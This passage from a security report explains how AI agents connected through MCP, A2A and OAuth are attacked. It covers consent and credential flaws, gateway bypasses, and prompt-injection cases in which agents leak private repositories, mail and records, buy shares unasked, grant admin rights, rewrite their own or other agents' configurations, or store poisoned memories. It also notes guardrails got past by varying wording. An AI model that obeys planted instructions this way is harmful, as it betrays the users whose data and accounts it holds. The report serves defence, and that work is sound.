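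Two of OAuth's usual protections fail here because the attacker controls the client. A server can require the return address to match the registered one exactly, but the attacker registered that address. MCP also requires a client to create a secret at the start and prove that it knows the secret when it redeems the code. This stops someone who intercepts another client's code from redeeming it, but here the attacker's own client made the request and knows the secret.

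The employee agreed that the proxy could use the records on behalf of the assistant, but the vendor's authorization server stored this as consent for the proxy, because it could not detect that the proxy had clients of its own. The attack requires all four of these conditions: a fixed identity for the proxy, automatic registration of clients, remembered consent at the vendor, and no consent prompt from the proxy itself.

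The required fix removes the last condition. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending anyone to the vendor. If the client isn't on the list, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the access requested at the vendor and the return address. If it stores the user's answer in a cookie, the cookie must apply only to that client. The proxy also uses a random value to match the vendor's reply to the request, and it may store that value in the browser only after the user has approved. If it stores the value earlier, an attacker can craft a request that bypasses the consent page. Even with these checks, the attack still works on an employee who approves an unfamiliar client without reading the page.

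Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecated automatic registration of this kind in July 2026. That method remains available for compatibility, and the project's policy allows at least twelve months before removal. The recommended replacement identifies a client by the web address of a document that describes it. An attacker can also publish such a document, so a proxy with a single fixed identity will still need to ask about each client.

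### The ServiceNow flaw

A flaw in ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use for support tickets and internal requests, shows how little proof of identity a product may require when another system passes on a request. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, found the flaw in October 2025 and described it in January 2026 under the name BodySnatcher.

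Outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams can pass users' messages to ServiceNow's chatbot engine, Virtual Agent, through an API. Each type of integration has a configuration record that contains a fixed secret, which the outside program uses to authenticate, and determines how ServiceNow matches a message's sender to a ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow added support for outside AI agents, it shipped new configuration records with its Now Assist AI Agents application.

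These records had two faults. Every customer's records used the same secret, so anyone who learned it could authenticate to any customer's system where the records were active. Anyone who presented the secret could also pose as a user by giving only that user's email address, and ServiceNow then treated the rest of the conversation as coming from that user. Single sign-on and multi-factor authentication didn't help, because this route involved neither.

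By themselves, the faults had a limited effect. An attacker could write to an organisation's support staff as a trusted colleague but couldn't read the replies, which went to a preset address. The AI agents made the problem much worse. Costello found that the same API could start any active agent the impersonated user had permission to run, even one the customer had never deployed to a chat channel. The API intended for outside agents required a login, but it placed its requests in the same queue as the API that didn't.

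ServiceNow also shipped an example agent that could create records in any table. In Costello's demonstration, an outsider who knew an administrator's email address had this agent create a new account and give that account administrator rights. The outsider then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

The agent asked for confirmation before each change. The attacker couldn't see the question, but could guess when the agent had asked it and send an approval, again posing as the administrator. A human approval step protects a system only if the approver has to give stronger proof of identity than the person who made the request.

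### ServiceNow's response

AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged the report the same day. A week later ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials, removed the example agent and emailed its customers. Customers who run the software themselves had to install updates.

The public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, dates from January 12, 2026 (GCVE, 2026). In it, ServiceNow says that someone without an account could impersonate another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, quotes the company as saying it was unaware of any exploitation against customers, and an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA two days after the record's publication also lists none. Customers who haven't updated may still be at risk. On November 8, 2026, a statistical model that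 forecasts attacks on known flaws estimated a 53% chance of exploitation attempts within 30 days.

AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it has a commercial interest in that ranking. Its description of the attack path is more useful, and ServiceNow's own account of the impersonation supports that description. By the test for boundary failures, this was an ordinary flaw in one vendor's product, because ServiceNow could fix it alone and did so within a week.

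But customers can recreate the same pattern in their own integrations. AppOmni advises them to require multi-factor authentication when ServiceNow links an outside identity to an account, review new agents before deployment, and disable unused ones. The script behind the linking setting also has to carry out the multi-factor check, so changing the setting alone isn't enough.

The fictional company has a milder version of the problem. Its billing vendor accepts the company's own credential rather than one that every customer shares, but anyone who obtains that credential can put any employee's name in the message.

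## How can credentials and replies reach the wrong party?

Flaws in the code that connects platforms can expose an agent's credentials even if its model ignores every planted instruction and its user approves only genuine login pages. Developers rarely write this code themselves. They build MCP clients and servers from software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code, and often put a gateway in front. Several flaws disclosed in 2026 were in this shared code.

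### A server that chooses where the client logs in

MCP lets a client use a server it has never contacted before, so the client often can't know in advance where to log in. It asks the server, which replies with the address of an authorization server. The client then fetches a document from that address. The document lists the sign-in page and the token endpoint, where the client exchanges a code for an access token. Belt points out in *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* that this design assumes the document is trustworthy because it comes from the authorization server.

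The official Python SDK relied on that assumption until September 2026. Suppose the support assistant uses this SDK and already has credentials at the mail vendor's authorization server. Its developers add an MCP server for tracking parcels, which an attacker happens to run. Based on the account in The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the attack could go like this:

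1. The assistant contacts the parcel server, which replies that a login is necessary.
2. The assistant asks where to log in. The parcel server gives an address that the attacker controls.
3. The document at that address lists the mail vendor's genuine sign-in page, but the attacker's token endpoint.
4. The assistant sends the employee's browser to the genuine page, and the employee approves.
5. The mail vendor's authorization server returns a code to the assistant through the browser.
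6. The assistant sends the code to the attacker's token endpoint, along with its client secret and its proof key, the one-time value that proves it started this login.
7. The attacker presents all three at the mail vendor's real token endpoint and receives an access token.

The code still works in the last step because the assistant never redeemed it at the real service. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test. The resulting token had all the application's permissions, and the client secret keeps working until someone changes it.

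The attack is simpler against applications that log in as themselves, without a user, because they send their credentials to the attacker's token endpoint without anyone having to approve it. The maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for these applications and 6.5 for those where a person signs in. The flaw affects clients that connect over HTTP and hold credentials for a real login service. It does not affect servers built with the SDK or clients that talk only to programs on the same machine.

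Belt reported the weakness to Anthropic's disclosure programme, which confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate because a public issue in the protocol's repository already covered the problem. There was no patch when Belt published the details. The maintainers released one on September 7.

Belt lists three missing checks. The SDK didn't compare the authorization server's name in the document with the address the document came from, although an existing OAuth standard requires this. It also didn't check that the listed addresses belonged to the authorization server, or that the authorization server had any connection to the MCP server. The last two checks are harder to apply strictly because a legitimate service may keep its sign-in page and token endpoint on different domains, and many companies use an outside firm's authorization server.

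### Issuer validation

*Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate* (DeCock, 2026) describes a mix-up attack, in which a user starts a login at an authorization server that the attacker controls. That server immediately redirects the browser to an honest one, where the user signs in as usual. The redirect isn't visible to the client, so when the client receives a code, it sends the code to the attacker's server, where the login began. RFC 9207, an OAuth standard, protects against this attack by adding the authorization server's issuer (the web address that identifies it) to the reply that brings the code back to the client.

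With issuer validation, the client records the issuer it expects before it opens the browser. The honest server's reply contains a different issuer, so the client stops. The client must check the issuer before it sends the code anywhere. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the rule requires the two values to match exactly.

Other OAuth protections don't stop this attack. The proof key doesn't help because the client sends it to the attacker along with the code. According to the Model Context Protocol project, naming the intended service in the request doesn't help either if the attacker's server intercepts the request before it reaches the legitimate server.

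Issuer validation has two weaknesses. An honest authorization server may omit its issuer from the reply, leaving the client nothing to compare. Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients must check the issuer when it is present, but for now they may accept a reply without one. The check also "provides no protection if the expected issuer was obtained from an unvalidated source", according to the MCP specification. In the parcel example, the attacker's document could name the mail vendor as the issuer. The reply would really come from the mail vendor, so the two values would match, but the code would still go to the attacker.

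The Python SDK therefore also needed an earlier check. In the fixed versions, 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, the client determines which login service to expect before fetching the document, and rejects the document if it names a different one. The table shows which check catches which form of the attack.

| What the malicious MCP server supplies | Reply after sign-in | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A document that names the real service but lists the attacker's token endpoint | Contains the real issuer, as expected | Compare the issuer in the document with the address it came from |
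| The attacker's own authorization server, which redirects the browser to the real one | Contains the real issuer instead of the attacker's | Issuer validation, if the real service includes its issuer |
| The attacker's own authorization server, for an application that logs in without a user | None | Compare with an issuer that the developer has written into the application |

The last row shows why two of the SDK's login components, ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider and PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider, stay exposed after the update. They log in without a browser, so there is no reply to check before the credentials leave the application. If the attacker's server gives consistent information about itself, the client cannot tell that the credentials belong elsewhere, and only the developer knows that they do. The maintainers' advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, warns that "upgrading changes nothing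 until you also pass issuer=".

A developer could easily miss this, because version 1.30.0 issues a warning of a type that Python hides by default. A third, outdated component has no setting for the issuer, so applications that use it have to switch to one of the other two. Developers also need to delete stored client registrations once, because the older ones aren't tied to a login service. If a client may have connected to a hostile server, its owner should change the secret and revoke the tokens.

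### Replies sent to the wrong client

On October 20, 2026, the MCP project published five advisories for its TypeScript SDK. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), the most serious one concerns the numbers that clients put on their requests so they can match each reply to its request. The SDK's clients all count up from 0, so two clients of the same server routinely send requests with the same number, which is harmless as long as the server keeps the clients separate.

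Many servers didn't. Their developers had created a single server object, or a single transport (the component that receives requests and returns replies), when the program started, and used it for every client. Suppose the records vendor runs such a server. Client A is the support assistant, and client B belongs to another of the vendor's customers. If the shared object keeps one return route for each number, this can happen:

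| Event | Return route for number 2 |
|---|---|
| A asks for a customer's record in its request number 2 | A |
| B asks for an order status in its own request number 2 | B |
| The server finds the record A asked for and sends it as reply number 2 | B |

Client B now has a customer record from the fictional company. It was waiting for a reply with that number, so it has no obvious reason to reject this one, and it may pass the record to its model as the order status. Both clients had valid tokens and requested only data they were allowed to access. The records platform's log would probably show two ordinary requests.

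Until the fix, developers could build servers this way by following the official instructions for connecting the SDK to four common web frameworks and runtimes. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) had already described the same collision in the SDK's 1.x line in February, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists the affected versions as 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. The maintainers fixed that line, but the 2.x line's separate server package had the fault from version 2.0.0 to 2.2.0.

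Version 2.3.0 prevents servers from sharing these objects between clients. An affected server stops working properly after the update until its developers change it to create a new server object and transport for each request or session. That change also fixes the flaw on older versions.

### Tokens and headers from elsewhere

Another of the October advisories concerns audience restriction. The TypeScript SDK didn't check which service a token was issued for. If the company used one authorization server for several services, a valid token for its calendar would have worked at its MCP server for customer records.

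The update adds the missing check but doesn't turn it on. According to KIberblick, developers must both tell the SDK which audience to expect and have their own token-checking function return the audience it finds. If they make only the first change, the server rejects every request. Developers who can't update yet can have their function refuse any token whose audience doesn't include their server.

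The remaining boundary flaw was in the client. A web server can answer a request by redirecting the client to another address. The SDK followed such redirects to any domain and sent along custom headers, which may contain an API key. For two types of redirect, it also sent the request body, which during a login could include the refresh token and the client secret. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* (2026) records the same flaw in the Python SDK. The fixed TypeScript client follows redirects only within the same origin (the same protocol, host and port).

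| Flaw | Fixed in | Is the update enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Python client sends login credentials to an attacker | 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 | Not for logins without a user, where the developer must also name the issuer |
| TypeScript server sends replies to the wrong client | 2.3.0 | No, developers must stop sharing server objects |
| TypeScript server accepts tokens for other services | 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 | No, developers must turn on the check and report the audience |
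| TypeScript client forwards headers and bodies to another domain | 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 | Yes, but exposed keys need replacing |

One of the other two October advisories describes how a single request can exhaust a server's memory. The fix also requires developers to set a limit themselves. The second advisory describes an experimental feature for long-running tasks that failed to tie each task to its session.

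### A gateway that accepted failed logins

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway for language models that can also put a company's MCP servers behind one address. Corgea, a security vendor, traces the flaw CVE-2026-59822 to a header that could carry either a LiteLLM key, which the gateway checks itself, or an OAuth token for one of the MCP servers behind the gateway, which only that server can check.

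The gateway first checked whether the header contained a valid LiteLLM key. If it didn't, the gateway treated the content as an OAuth token for a downstream server, created an empty identity and let the request continue. An attacker could therefore reach the MCP tools by putting any value in the header.

This fallback does little harm if the server behind the gateway uses OAuth, since that server will reject an invented token. But LiteLLM didn't check whether the server used OAuth, and a server that relies on the gateway to authenticate callers has no second check. Since version 1.84.0, the gateway has used the fallback only if every server in the request is set up for OAuth, and it refuses any request whose target server it can't identify.

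According to the vendor's advisory, as reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an attacker could list and call the configured tools and reach the services behind them. The advisory doesn't mention theft of the gateway's model keys. The damage to the fictional company would be minor if it had connected only a server that looks up opening hours, but serious if it had connected one that edits customer records.

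MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), the official record of the flaw, includes a July 9 assessment by the US agency CISA that lists no exploitation. On September 2, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and set a September 16 deadline for fixing it, according to the copy of the entry in Intruder's *CVE-2026-59822*. CISA adds flaws to the catalogue when it has evidence of active exploitation, but a listing doesn't show how many organisations attackers reached or what they took.

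Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* describes an earlier flaw in the same LiteLLM login path, which also came from mishandling a failed key check. The flaw gave attackers access to MCP servers that the operator had opened to all keys, and version 1.81.16 fixed it. Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) reports that on November 18, CISA listed a different LiteLLM flaw as exploited.

This was an ordinary bug by the test for boundary failures, because LiteLLM's developers could fix it alone. But it arose from an attempt to relay other services' tokens, which the MCP specification forbids.

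### What the July revision changed

MCP launched in November 2024 without authorization rules. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces how each later version added some, beginning with an OAuth framework in March 2025. The version of July 28, 2026, made six changes to authorization, and the requirement to validate issuers is the most important against the attacks above.

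Another change requires a client to tie stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them, and to register again if an MCP server switches to a different authorization server. A client that registers automatically must also declare whether it is a web or a desktop application. DeCock shows how an authorization server can use this declaration to check return addresses more strictly, for example by allowing an unencrypted address only if it points to the user's own machine. The other three changes clarify how clients request refresh tokens, how they ask for additional scopes, and where they find an authorization server's details.

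The revision also removed sessions, the opening handshake, and the session identifier that clients had attached to later requests. The Model Context Protocol maintainers did this mainly so that operators can run many copies of a server and send each request to any of them. They also dropped the command for listing tasks, because without sessions a server couldn't safely limit the list to the requesting client's tasks.

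Security was also an argument for removing sessions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* describes a flaw in the Python SDK that let one authenticated client send requests into another client's session if it knew the session's identifier. The identifiers were random, so an attacker had to find one in a log or on the network. The flaw did not affect servers without sessions.

The new version also allows a server to question the user only while it is processing a request from the client, so every question results from something the user or the agent started. Tool lists now indicate whether a client may share a stored copy between users.

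### The dispute over who has to check

The maintainers say the authorization changes bring MCP closer to how companies already use OAuth. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, agrees that none of the ideas are new and argues that the revision mainly makes existing trust relationships explicit, such as which authorization server is responsible for which MCP server. Making them explicit matters more in MCP than in most OAuth deployments, because one client may deal with many servers and several authorization servers.

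Kale (2026) objects in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. With sessions gone, a security check at the start of a connection is no longer enough, and every request needs its own check. A server also has to tie a long-running task to the caller's identity instead of the connection.

Kale's main example is the identifier, or handle, that now replaces the session and appears in the conversation. An attacker who can read the conversation may learn the handle, and one who can plant text there may insert a different one. Kale calls a handle obtained this way a valid credential, but that is true only if the server accepts it without checking who is calling. The Python SDK's old session identifiers had the same problem. However, they were hidden in a header, whereas the model reads the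 handle. The maintainers consider this an advantage because the model can combine handles from different tools, but it also lets an attacker plant an instruction that asks the model for the handle.

The SDK flaws support Kale's broader complaint about developers, though the July revision only partly explains them. The request-number collision appeared in the 1.x SDK months before the revision, but GCVE notes that it is most common in deployments without sessions, which the revision encourages. The duty to check a token's audience also predates the revision. According to Dhamsania, the rules have since June 2025 treated MCP servers as OAuth services and required clients to name the server a token is for. More than a year later, the official TypeScript SDK still left the audience check to each developer.

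An SDK can do some of this work. The TypeScript SDK's maintainers had it do so for shared server objects and accepted that the update would break existing servers. They made the audience check optional, probably for compatibility, since a mandatory check would cause a server to reject everyone if its token-checking function didn't report the audience.

Dhamsania recommends a gateway for companies with more than a handful of servers, so that the same identity checks apply to all of them. This would help with servers whose developers never turned on the audience check. But a flaw in the gateway can also expose many servers at once. Before version 1.84.0, a faulty fallback in the LiteLLM gateway could expose every server behind it that had no login of its own.

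## How do planted instructions move from one platform to another?

A company can install every SDK and gateway update and still have an assistant that follows an attacker's instructions. In a prompt injection, the attacker gets the assistant to use its own credentials for the attacker's purpose, without having to steal them.

Suppose an outsider wants to receive the invoices of one of the fictional company's customers. The attack could go like this:

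1. The outsider sends the company an email that looks like a complaint about a late invoice. Further down, it contains text addressed to the assistant, asking for a change to the customer's invoice address.
2. Maria, in support, asks the assistant to summarise the day's billing complaints.
3. The assistant searches the mailbox with Maria's read-only token. The mail platform validates the token and returns the messages, including the outsider's.
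4. The program around the model adds these messages to the company's standing instructions, the list of tools and Maria's question. The model receives everything as one sequence of text.
5. The model treats the planted text as part of the job and writes a request to the billing agent.
6. The billing agent verifies the company's credential and opens a task to change the address.
7. Maria receives an accurate summary of the complaints, which need not mention the change.

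The read-only scope worked, since the assistant neither sent nor deleted any mail. But that scope applies only on the mail platform and can't limit what a message leads the assistant to do on other platforms. The billing vendor receives a well-formed request from a customer it knows, written in the assistant's own words, rather than the email itself, so a filter for suspicious text would probably find nothing. The mistake happens in step 5, inside the model, where neither platform can observe it.

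Developers mark where an email begins and ends, and train models to give its text less weight. However, the marks are part of the same input, and models only learn a tendency to respect them, whereas an operating system enforces its access rules. Attackers can also imitate trusted text. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) summarises a July paper on attacks that disguised instructions as trusted metadata and targeted four products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

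Limits on a connector may not help either. OpenAI says its connector constraints restrict what an agent can ask a connector to do but don't filter the data that comes back. An agent that is only allowed to search the inbox can still receive the outsider's email.

### Content in a connected account

The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this route with GitHub's official MCP server in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025). In the demonstration, a user has several private code repositories and a public one, where anyone can report a problem by filing an issue. The attacker files an issue that contains instructions. The user then asks Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues.

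The model followed the planted text, read the private repositories and put what it found into a public pull request (a proposed change). The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix this with a patch to its server, because the server's code isn't at fault. It recommends a rule outside the model that limits an agent to one repository per session, and says this preserves full functionality within authorised limits. That seems optimistic for developers who routinely work on a library in one repository and the program that uses it in another.

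In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan MCP tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as credentials. The scan blocks leaks of those secrets, but it would probably have missed this one, since a salary doesn't look like a credential.

A similar attack worked on a newer GitHub product in 2026. *GitLost*, a July post by Levi for the security firm Noma, describes a test of GitHub Agentic Workflows, which start an AI agent when something happens in a repository. The test workflow ran whenever an issue was assigned, and it could read the organisation's other repositories and post comments. Levi filed an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and an automation assigned it. The agent then posted the contents of a file from a private repository as a public comment.

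Levi's attack didn't require an employee to ask the agent anything, whereas Invariant Labs' attack began only when a user asked about the issues. GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but Levi got past them by trying variations until adding one word changed the model's response. The attack also depended on the workflow's access to private repositories, which an organisation can withhold.

The Next Web's *GitLost* reported that GitHub had not changed its code or documented the flaw. According to Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a vendor's newsletter, GitHub later updated its documentation, but Noma says the design flaw remains.

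In August 2026, the security firm Zenity showed that one email could trigger actions on several platforms. Notebookcheck reports that a user asked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to summarise an inbox containing the attacker's email. The attacker obtained the contents of the user's Gmail, gained access to their entire Google Drive, and took over their Slack and X accounts. The attack worked even when the assistant was set to ask before acting. Zenity calls this kind of attack PleaseFix, and the Cloud Security Alliance says it affected five browsers with built-in agents.

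### Descriptions supplied by a server

A model reads an MCP server's tool descriptions before it calls any tools. In tool poisoning, the server's operator, or someone who has taken it over, puts instructions in those descriptions. The GitHub attack, by contrast, worked with entirely trustworthy tools.

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists several variants. A server can behave well until customers have connected it, then change its behavior. A tool can also ask for arguments it doesn't need, such as the conversation history. If the support assistant used a parcel-tracking tool like that, the model might send a customer's record along with the parcel number, and the employee would still get the right delivery date.

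A2A agent cards create the same vulnerability. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes an attack on systems that put the cards directly into a model's input when planning a handoff. The model treats an instruction planted in the card as part of its task and can send sensitive user data to an address the attacker controls.

An agent's card can do harm even if it contains no instructions. LevelBlue, a security company, points out that the delegating agent chooses between other agents by reading what their cards claim. A rogue agent can therefore exaggerate its abilities to win tasks and the data that comes with them. A cryptographic signature can prove who published the card, but not that its claims are true.

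Both forms of poisoning require the victim to connect to the attacker's server or agent. Attackers can talk a user into connecting, but a flaw in Kiro, Amazon Web Services' programming tool, let them make the connection without persuading the user. Adversa AI describes how researchers at the security firm Intezer hid text one pixel high on a web page. When Kiro read the page, it rewrote its own list of MCP servers and started one that the attacker controlled, with the developer's privileges. Kiro was vulnerable because it could edit the file that determines which servers it trusts. Version 0.11.130 fixed the flaw, which received a severity score of up to 8.8 out of 10.

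### A weak agent that recruits a stronger one

In ServiceNow's Now Assist, an agent that can't finish a task can get help from another agent. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni showed how an attacker could exploit this.

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As this user, Costello filed a ticket and wrote instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the contents of a ticket the user couldn't open into the new one, with the help of other agents if necessary.

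When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the second agent copied the confidential text into the low-privileged user's own ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello had agents give an attacker's account the administrator role and send data out by email.

Technically, nothing violated the access rules. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, and the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. But the rules could not account for the fact that a different user had written the instruction.

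Costello traces the attack to three defaults. The available language models supported discovery, which let agents find one another. ServiceNow put agents deployed to the same chat channel on the same team and made each published agent discoverable. An administrator who published two agents therefore also connected them, perhaps without realising it.

ServiceNow confirmed that this behavior was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello described it to The Hacker News (2025) as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". That makes it a boundary failure by the earlier test, although ServiceNow could have reduced the risk on its own by shipping agents that weren't discoverable. The attack works only if the tools run without supervision. AppOmni recommends requiring approval for powerful tools and separating agents into small teams.

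### A remote agent that adds instructions

Unit 42 studied what happens if a remote agent, such as the fictional company's billing agent, is malicious. It built a financial assistant with access to a user's portfolio and a research assistant that supplies market news, and had them communicate over A2A.

A remote agent can ask for more input during an A2A task, and in the first experiment the research assistant used this to ask a series of harmless-looking questions. In its answers, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its standing instructions, its tools and the earlier conversation with the user. In the second experiment, the research assistant added instructions that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares. The user had asked only for news, and a typical chat product would have shown them nothing else.

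Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling. It built both agents and found no flaw in A2A, so there was no vendor patch to wait for. Unit 42 had not observed the attack in the wild. The second experiment assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, though the first experiment showed one way to find out.

In Unit 42's account, the financial assistant bought the shares itself, with its own authority. Okta, which sells identity software, is therefore wrong to write that the research agent inherited access to the share-buying tool and that a narrower token for that agent would have stopped the trade. Narrowing a delegate's token, known as attenuation, limits what the delegate can do directly, but its output can still lead the agent that delegated the task to take a harmful action itself.

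Unit 42 considers A2A more exposed than MCP because MCP servers are typically simple programs that keep no history, while a remote agent can remember the conversation and adapt. This difference is one of common practice, since an MCP server's operator can also put a model behind it and vary the replies.

### The attacks of July 2026

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days in July by exploiting the same underlying flaw. Adversa AI lists the four as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors, memory poisoning and forged browser clicks, though the first and last appear to be the same attack.

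That attack, found by the firm Manifold Security, starts with another extension in the user's browser. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic had already limited web pages to triggering nine fixed tasks in Claude for Chrome, some of which read Gmail, Google Docs or the calendar. A click on a page element starts a task, but Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click came from a person, so the other extension could forge one. Claude still asked for approval by default, but if the user had turned that off, it read the data silently.

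Manifold reported the problem on May 21. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* says Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and later closed them as resolved. Adversa AI reported that the attack still worked on July 7. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) described a broader demonstration in which one extension could hijack AI features in five browser products.

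The ChatGPT attack needed one click on a prepared link. Zenity Labs, which named the attack AgentForger, found that the link could carry instructions into ChatGPT's tool for building agents. The tool then created an agent, attached the victim's mail and chat connectors, turned off approvals and put the agent into service. No consent page appeared because the victim had already authorised the connectors. The agent then collected new instructions from the attacker every five minutes, according to The Decoder. TechRadar reports in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions and detected no abuse.

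The forged click comes from the attacker's own extension, so it doesn't fit Adversa AI's conclusion that the entry point in all four cases was content the agent read rather than code the attacker ran. With both the forged click and the prepared link, a product accepted an instruction without establishing who gave it. Both were ordinary bugs that one vendor could fix, but the memory attack is harder to repair.

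### Instructions that stay behind

Many personal assistants store facts about the user in a memory that they consult in later conversations. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) presents MemGhost, a method for planting a false entry in that memory with one email. The agent processes the email, saves the attacker's false claim and gives the user an ordinary-looking reply. In a later session, the agent relies on the false memory to answer the user's question. The email is no longer in the model's input by then, so inspecting that session's messages would not reveal where the claim came from.

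Radware's *ZombieAgent* combined a planted memory with a way to spread. ChatGPT read a malicious email through its mail connector. The email contained instructions to collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then mailed the same message to each address. OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025.

Agents can also pass instructions to one another through files. WorkOS's *How to secure AI agent delegation and multi-agent communication* (2026) recounts a 2025 demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which programming agents from several vendors shared one project folder. An injected instruction made GitHub's Copilot rewrite Claude's configuration file, so that Claude ran the attacker's code the next time it started. Claude could then rewrite Copilot's configuration. The two agents never exchanged a message, so checks on agent-to-agent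 traffic would not have caught the attack.

Some of this spread may be easy to reduce. Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL studied instructions that spread through the prompt files agents load each time they run. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that a one-paragraph warning cut the spread to nearly zero. An attacker who knows the warning might still write instructions that get around it.

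### How often the attacks succeed

Invariant Labs, AppOmni and Unit 42 report that their attacks worked, but not how many attempts failed. Their results date from 2025, and newer models may resist the same text. PleaseFix is evidence that products were still vulnerable in August 2026, but it doesn't give a success rate either.

Mellafe Zuvic's test of 27 models provides rates, but they are averages for one type of action, so they don't show how a particular current model would respond to a hostile email.

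Developers also publish injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. To compare these results, a reader needs to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could revise the text after a failure, and which safeguards were in place. A model on its own may give a very different result from the same model behind a product's filters and approval prompts.

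The number of attempts matters most when the success rate is low. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
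| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a model becomes ten times less likely to follow a planted instruction, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and several employees' assistants may read each one sent to a shared mailbox.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose one company in a hundred has an assistant that always follows a certain email, while the other 99 have assistants that never do. The average success rate is 1%, but sending that email 100 times to one randomly chosen company still has only a 1% chance of working at all. Sending it once to each of 100 randomly chosen companies brings the chance of at least one success back to about 63%.

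Attackers also learn from failures, as Levi did with GitHub's guardrails, so later attempts may have better odds than the first. MemGhost optimises an email before sending it, without access to the target's configuration, so that it succeeds across a range of models, standing instructions and operating modes. Even the first email the victim receives may therefore be the product of many trials. But a company that notices the early failures can block the sender, and a vendor can change the product before the hundredth attempt.

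## How does data leave through calls that are allowed?

An agent that follows a planted instruction can read private data with its own valid credentials, but the attacker still has to receive that data. Exfiltration therefore needs a path from a private source, through the agent, to an outlet the attacker can read.

Suppose the outsider's email is already in the model's input and asks for a customer's record. The path could continue like this:

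1. The assistant looks up the record with Maria's token, which permits this.
2. The model copies part of the record into something it is allowed to write, such as a link in its answer.
3. A program that displays or processes the answer contacts the address in the link, which belongs to the outsider.

Each step is normal on its own platform. The last step works because a web address can contain text, such as the search terms on a results page, and the server that receives the request can log the full address. A request to fetch a picture can therefore also send that server a customer's record.

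Outlets differ in who makes the final transfer, and this determines whether the company has any chance of noticing it.

| Outlet | Who makes the transfer | What the company's own network controls can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Image or link that a client fetches by itself | The employee's browser or mail program | A request, possibly to a trusted address |
| Link preview | A chat platform's servers | Only the agent's message to the chat platform |
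| Browsing by a hosted agent | The AI vendor's servers | Nothing |
| Upload to an approved API | The program or sandbox in which the agent runs code | At most, a connection to an approved address |
| Reply in a shared place | The chat or ticket platform | An ordinary message |

### An image in the answer

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker use an image to get data out. The attacker needed the image because Copilot could read an employee's mail and files but could not send email itself. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public disclosures by Aim Security, which found the flaw.

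An attacker sent an employee an email with instructions worded as if for a human reader, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Its answer then included an image whose address contained confidential text. Microsoft's filter for removing outside links from answers missed links written in a less common form.

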